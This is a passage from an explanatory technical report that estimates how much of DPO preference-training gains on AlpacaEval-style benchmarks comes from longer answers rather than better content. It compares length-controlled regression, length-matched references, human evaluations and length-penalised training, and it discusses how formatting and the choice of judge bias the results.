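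### What the regression gives for DPO models

The table applies this method to runs that have both kinds of win rate from before and after training. The last column shows how much of the raw gain disappears after correction.

| Model | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 → 308 words | 22.6% → 25.8% | 22.9% → 26.3% | none |
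| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | – | 4.6% → 17.7% | 9.2% → 22.9% | none |
| Snorkel's model, best of 16 | 1,676 → 2,616 characters | 14.7% → 34.9% | 17.1% → 30.0% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, three rounds with PairRM | 1,676 → 2,189 characters | 14.7% → 23.4% | 17.1% → 22.3% | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 296 → 218 words | 14.7% → 12.6% | 13.9% → 23.3% | undefined |

The second row is from the comparison by Huang and colleagues, and the fourth is from *Self-Play Preference Optimization*. Both Mistral-based rows take their starting raw win rate from the public leaderboard. Snorkel's row includes the benefit of choosing the best of 16 answers, so 36% is not an estimate for DPO alone.

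The Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 2 results are from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University. The researchers used 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. The Llama 2 model's answers became 26% shorter, although the chosen answer was longer in 59% of the pairs. The researchers fine-tuned on the chosen answers before running DPO, so the fine-tuning may have caused the shortening.

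The percentage of a gain explained by length can also be meaningless. In the Llama 2 result, there was no raw gain to explain because the raw win rate fell by 2 points. The length-controlled win rate rose by 9 points, so shorter answers seem to have hidden an improvement.

The share of the gain that length explains can also change during training. In the PairRM run, the length-controlled win rate rose more than the raw win rate in the first round, then fell over the next two rounds while the raw rate kept rising. By this method, length explained none of the first-round gain but more than 100% of the gain over the next two rounds.

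Newer methods' gains over DPO need not depend on length either. *MaPPO* (2025) presents a variant of DPO that also uses a reward model's scores. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it beat iterative DPO by 5.1 points in raw win rate and 5.3 points in length-controlled win rate, with slightly shorter answers. But controlling for length greatly lowered both models' win rates, with iterative DPO's falling from 57.0% to 33.8%.

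### Comparing answers with references of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoided the regression by changing the reference answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer every AlpacaEval instruction five times, at 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer from the tested model with the reference in the same length range, so a model can no longer gain simply by writing more than the reference.

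A comparison of the Tülu 2 models with and without DPO gives the most direct published estimate of how much length contributes to DPO's win-rate gain, because it uses the same pairs of models on both benchmarks. The figures are win rates, with gains in percentage points.

| Size | AlpacaEval | Gain | AdapAlpaca | Gain | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 | 1.53 |
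| 13B | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 | 1.37 |
| 70B | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 | 1.37 |

Matching length therefore removes 32% of the gain at 7B, 21% at 13B and 16% at 70B. DPO lengthened answers by a similar proportion at every size (39%, 44% and 45%), so differences in growth do not explain why matching length removes less of the gain in larger models. However, the 39% increase at 7B is much larger than the 15% in Tülu 2's own report.

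Hu and colleagues summarise the result inconsistently. They say that length amplified the gain because "the win rate in AlpacaEval is higher than in AdapAlpaca", but all six win rates are lower on AlpacaEval, and only the gains are higher. They get this right elsewhere, and their conclusion that length adds to DPO's gain does follow from the gains.

The shares are different in log-odds, because all these win rates are low and a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near zero. On that scale, matching length removes 47% of the gain at 7B, 44% at 13B and 33% at 70B, so length explains between a third and a half of the improvement. The order of the models is the same as in percentage points. It is hard to say which scale is right, because leaderboards display percentage points but log-odds allow a fairer comparison between models that start from different win rates.

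Sampling error is also a problem. With 805 instructions, the standard error of each difference in gains would be about 2 points if its four win rates were independent. The win rates share instructions and answers, so the true error is probably smaller, but a difference of 1.4 points at any one size could still be due to chance. The direction of the difference is more convincing than the exact shares because it is the same at three sizes.

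The length ranges are also wide enough to distort the comparison. Before DPO, the Tülu 2 models averaged 184 to 204 words, at the boundary between the two lowest ranges, whose references average 146 and 355 words. DPO raised the averages to between 267 and 283 words, which must have moved many answers into the higher range. An answer that grows from 190 to 210 words is then compared with references averaging 355 words instead of 146. This probably understates the matched gain and overstates the share due to length.

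### What people prefer when lengths are similar

Hu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, though not of the Tülu 2 models. They told GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B to answer concisely or in detail. Twenty-five people from the technology industry who knew language models well then compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers and with AdapAlpaca's references.

The researchers criticise the length-controlled rate because it often differed from people's preferences. For one set of GPT-4 Turbo answers, written under an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical, the length-controlled rate was 49.4%, while people preferred the answers 66.7% of the time. But those people were comparing answers of unequal length, and the length-controlled rate is meant to estimate the win rate at equal length. It is fairer to use people's verdicts against the length-matched references,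 where the same answers won 58.9% of the time. The regression still seems to have corrected too much, but by about 10 points instead of 17.

The table gives two estimates, from the same data, of how much length contributes to the win-rate gain when a model switches from concise to detailed answers. Each estimate is the share of the gain that disappears under that method.

| Model | Model judge, regression | People, length-matched references |
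|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 75% | 13% |

For Llama and Qwen, people disliked the concise answers almost as much when the references were of similar length. This suggests the short answers were worse in ways other than being short. The two lowest figures may be underestimates, though, because the shortest references average 146 words, and a very concise answer would still have been compared with a much longer one.

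The methods differ similarly for the 70B Tülu 2 model with DPO, where the regression adds about 5 points to the win rate and AdapAlpaca adds only about 2. These results suggest that estimates from the regression are likely to be somewhat too high. They don't provide a human estimate for DPO itself, because an instruction to write in detail may add more useful content than preference training does.

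### Training models whose answers stay short

Park and colleagues could compare R-DPO at low β with ordinary DPO at β = 0.5 without correcting any scores, because the models wrote at about the same length. With GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO's win rate against the dataset's answers was higher than ordinary DPO's by close to 20% in dialogue and close to 15% in summarisation, presumably in percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant.

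Preference training can therefore produce large gains without making answers longer. GPT-4's preference for long answers cannot explain a difference in win rate between models whose answers have the same average length, unless the R-DPO models had a better mix of short and long answers.

However, the models differed in β as well as in the length penalty, so the 20% and 15% are not shares of DPO's gain. At β = 0.5 a model stays close to its starting point, so the comparison shows what letting a model move further from that point adds when length is held down. Measuring what length contributes to ordinary DPO requires two models with the same β, one with the penalty and one without.

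Park and colleagues also trained such pairs. The penalty made answers much shorter, but the win rate rose slightly in dialogue and fell slightly in summarisation, neither significantly. These results suggest that DPO's extra length contributed almost nothing, but they are imprecise. With 256 prompts per model, the 90% interval for the difference between two win rates near 50% is about 7 points either way. If DPO had gained 20 points over the SFT model, length could account for a third of that gain without producing a significant difference.

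The results also vary between experiments. When Nguyen and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the same dialogue data, the win rate with GPT-4 as judge fell by 13 points. They used a different model, judge version and settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

More fundamentally, a penalised model may improve in different ways from an ordinary one, so its score cannot show how much of the ordinary model's gain came from length. Suppose DPO gains 15 points, 10 of them from length, and R-DPO also gains 15 points, all from better content. The equal gains would show that the extra length was unnecessary, even though it produced two-thirds of DPO's gain. Park and colleagues think something like this happened in dialogue, where the penalised model kept improving after the ordinary one had stalled.

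The opposite experiment rewards only length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of shortening vision-language models' answers, cites Singhal and colleagues' work on PPO as the clearest case of a quality gain that is mostly length. On WebGPT, their length-only reward produced three-quarters of ordinary PPO's gain over the SFT model, measured from a 50% win rate. Length alone was therefore nearly enough to produce the gain, but this doesn't show that ordinary PPO's gain came from length. The experiment also used PPO rather than DPO, and no one has published the same test for DPO on these datasets.

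If both findings held for one model, length alone would produce three-quarters of the win-rate gain, and training without extra length would produce all of it. These shares can add up to more than 100% because a judge can prefer the same answer for its length or for its content.

### Is some of the extra length worth having?

All of these estimates try to remove the effect of length, but readers often want a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for reducing length bias, questions in its limitations section whether human preferences should be unrelated to length. People tend to favour detailed answers, which take more words, and sometimes ask for them. A correction that removes the whole effect of length therefore also removes the value of that detail from the estimate.

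Hu and colleagues tested whether their GPT-4 judge rewards length without information. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. References of 800 to 1,000 words beat GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers less often (67.0%) than references of 600 to 800 words did (71.2%). The judge therefore does not always prefer longer text, and at least some of the effect that a regression attributes to length must come from content.

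In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 compared with one trained on simpler labels. The paper attributes the low score to the length correction, because GPT-4o favoured long answers and the model learned to write them. A perfect correction would remove only the undeserved credit for length, so the score understates the model's quality only if the correction went too far.

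*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examines DPO in models that can both interpret and produce images. It scored answers to questions about images by how many correct details they contained. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with mean answer length across training methods, but only 0.50 with length within the DPO model's own answers. The DPO model also had the highest accuracy on a test with very short answers, where extra words could not help. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but these results don't show how much.

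The correct length is also unclear for many prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Its researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, and changing only those limits moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. That 6-point range is nearly twice the 3.4 points that ordinary DPO added in the same study. A small length-controlled gain could therefore come entirely from a better choice of length.

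### Formatting and the choice of judge

A length-controlled win rate can still include credit for style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed it, and asked judges to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would give each version a win rate of 50%, counting ties as half a win. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and about 200 pairs for each feature, the win rate of the version with the feature was 89.5% for bold text, 86.8% for emojis and 75.8% for lists.

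They also found that models can learn these habits through DPO. Llama 3 8B used more bold text or lists after training on pairs labelled by a reward model biased towards them. In a regression that controls only for length, the model term includes some of the effect of formatting, which then looks like quality. The length term may also include some of it, since long answers have more room for headings and lists. Formatting can therefore make the estimated share of length too low or too high.

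Whether the judge is a person or a model matters too. In the data that Zhang and colleagues compiled, the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval were 36% longer than those it rejected, while the answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena were 20% longer. The prompts and models differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares model judges with human annotators more directly. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, but two smaller judges, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them slightly less. The average excess was 4.7 points, or 6.5 without three judges of low validity. When people called a comparison a tie but the judge chose a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

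The estimate of length's share therefore depends on which judge produced the win rates and what they are meant to measure. If they are meant to predict what people choose, the correction should remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeds people's own. Measuring quality apart from length requires removing the whole preference, which will make length's share larger.

This distinction still matters in newer evaluations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined models that judge medical answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better on longer conversations, after controlling for which model wrote the answer. Longer answers also scored higher against a written rubric. A longer medical answer may mention a warning sign that a shorter one leaves out, so the association could reflect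 bias, thoroughness or both.

### Why no single percentage holds

In the DPO runs with usable before-and-after scores, length explains 0–40% of the raw win-rate gain, based on the regression. For Tülu 2, comparison with length-matched references gives 16–32%, or 33–47% in log-odds. A quarter to a half is a reasonable estimate for runs in which answers grew by about 30–45% and a GPT-4 judge compared them. No evidence supports applying this estimate to DPO in general, and the later rounds of the PairRM run fall far outside that range.

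Much of the variation in length's share of the gain is real, because DPO lengthens answers by different amounts and models learn different things from it. The rest comes from how researchers define the share. In the invented example, the same coefficients gave 49%, 55% or 61%, depending only on the order of the calculation and the scale. Real estimates also depend on whether researchers count useful detail as length or as quality, which they can't settle with a regression.
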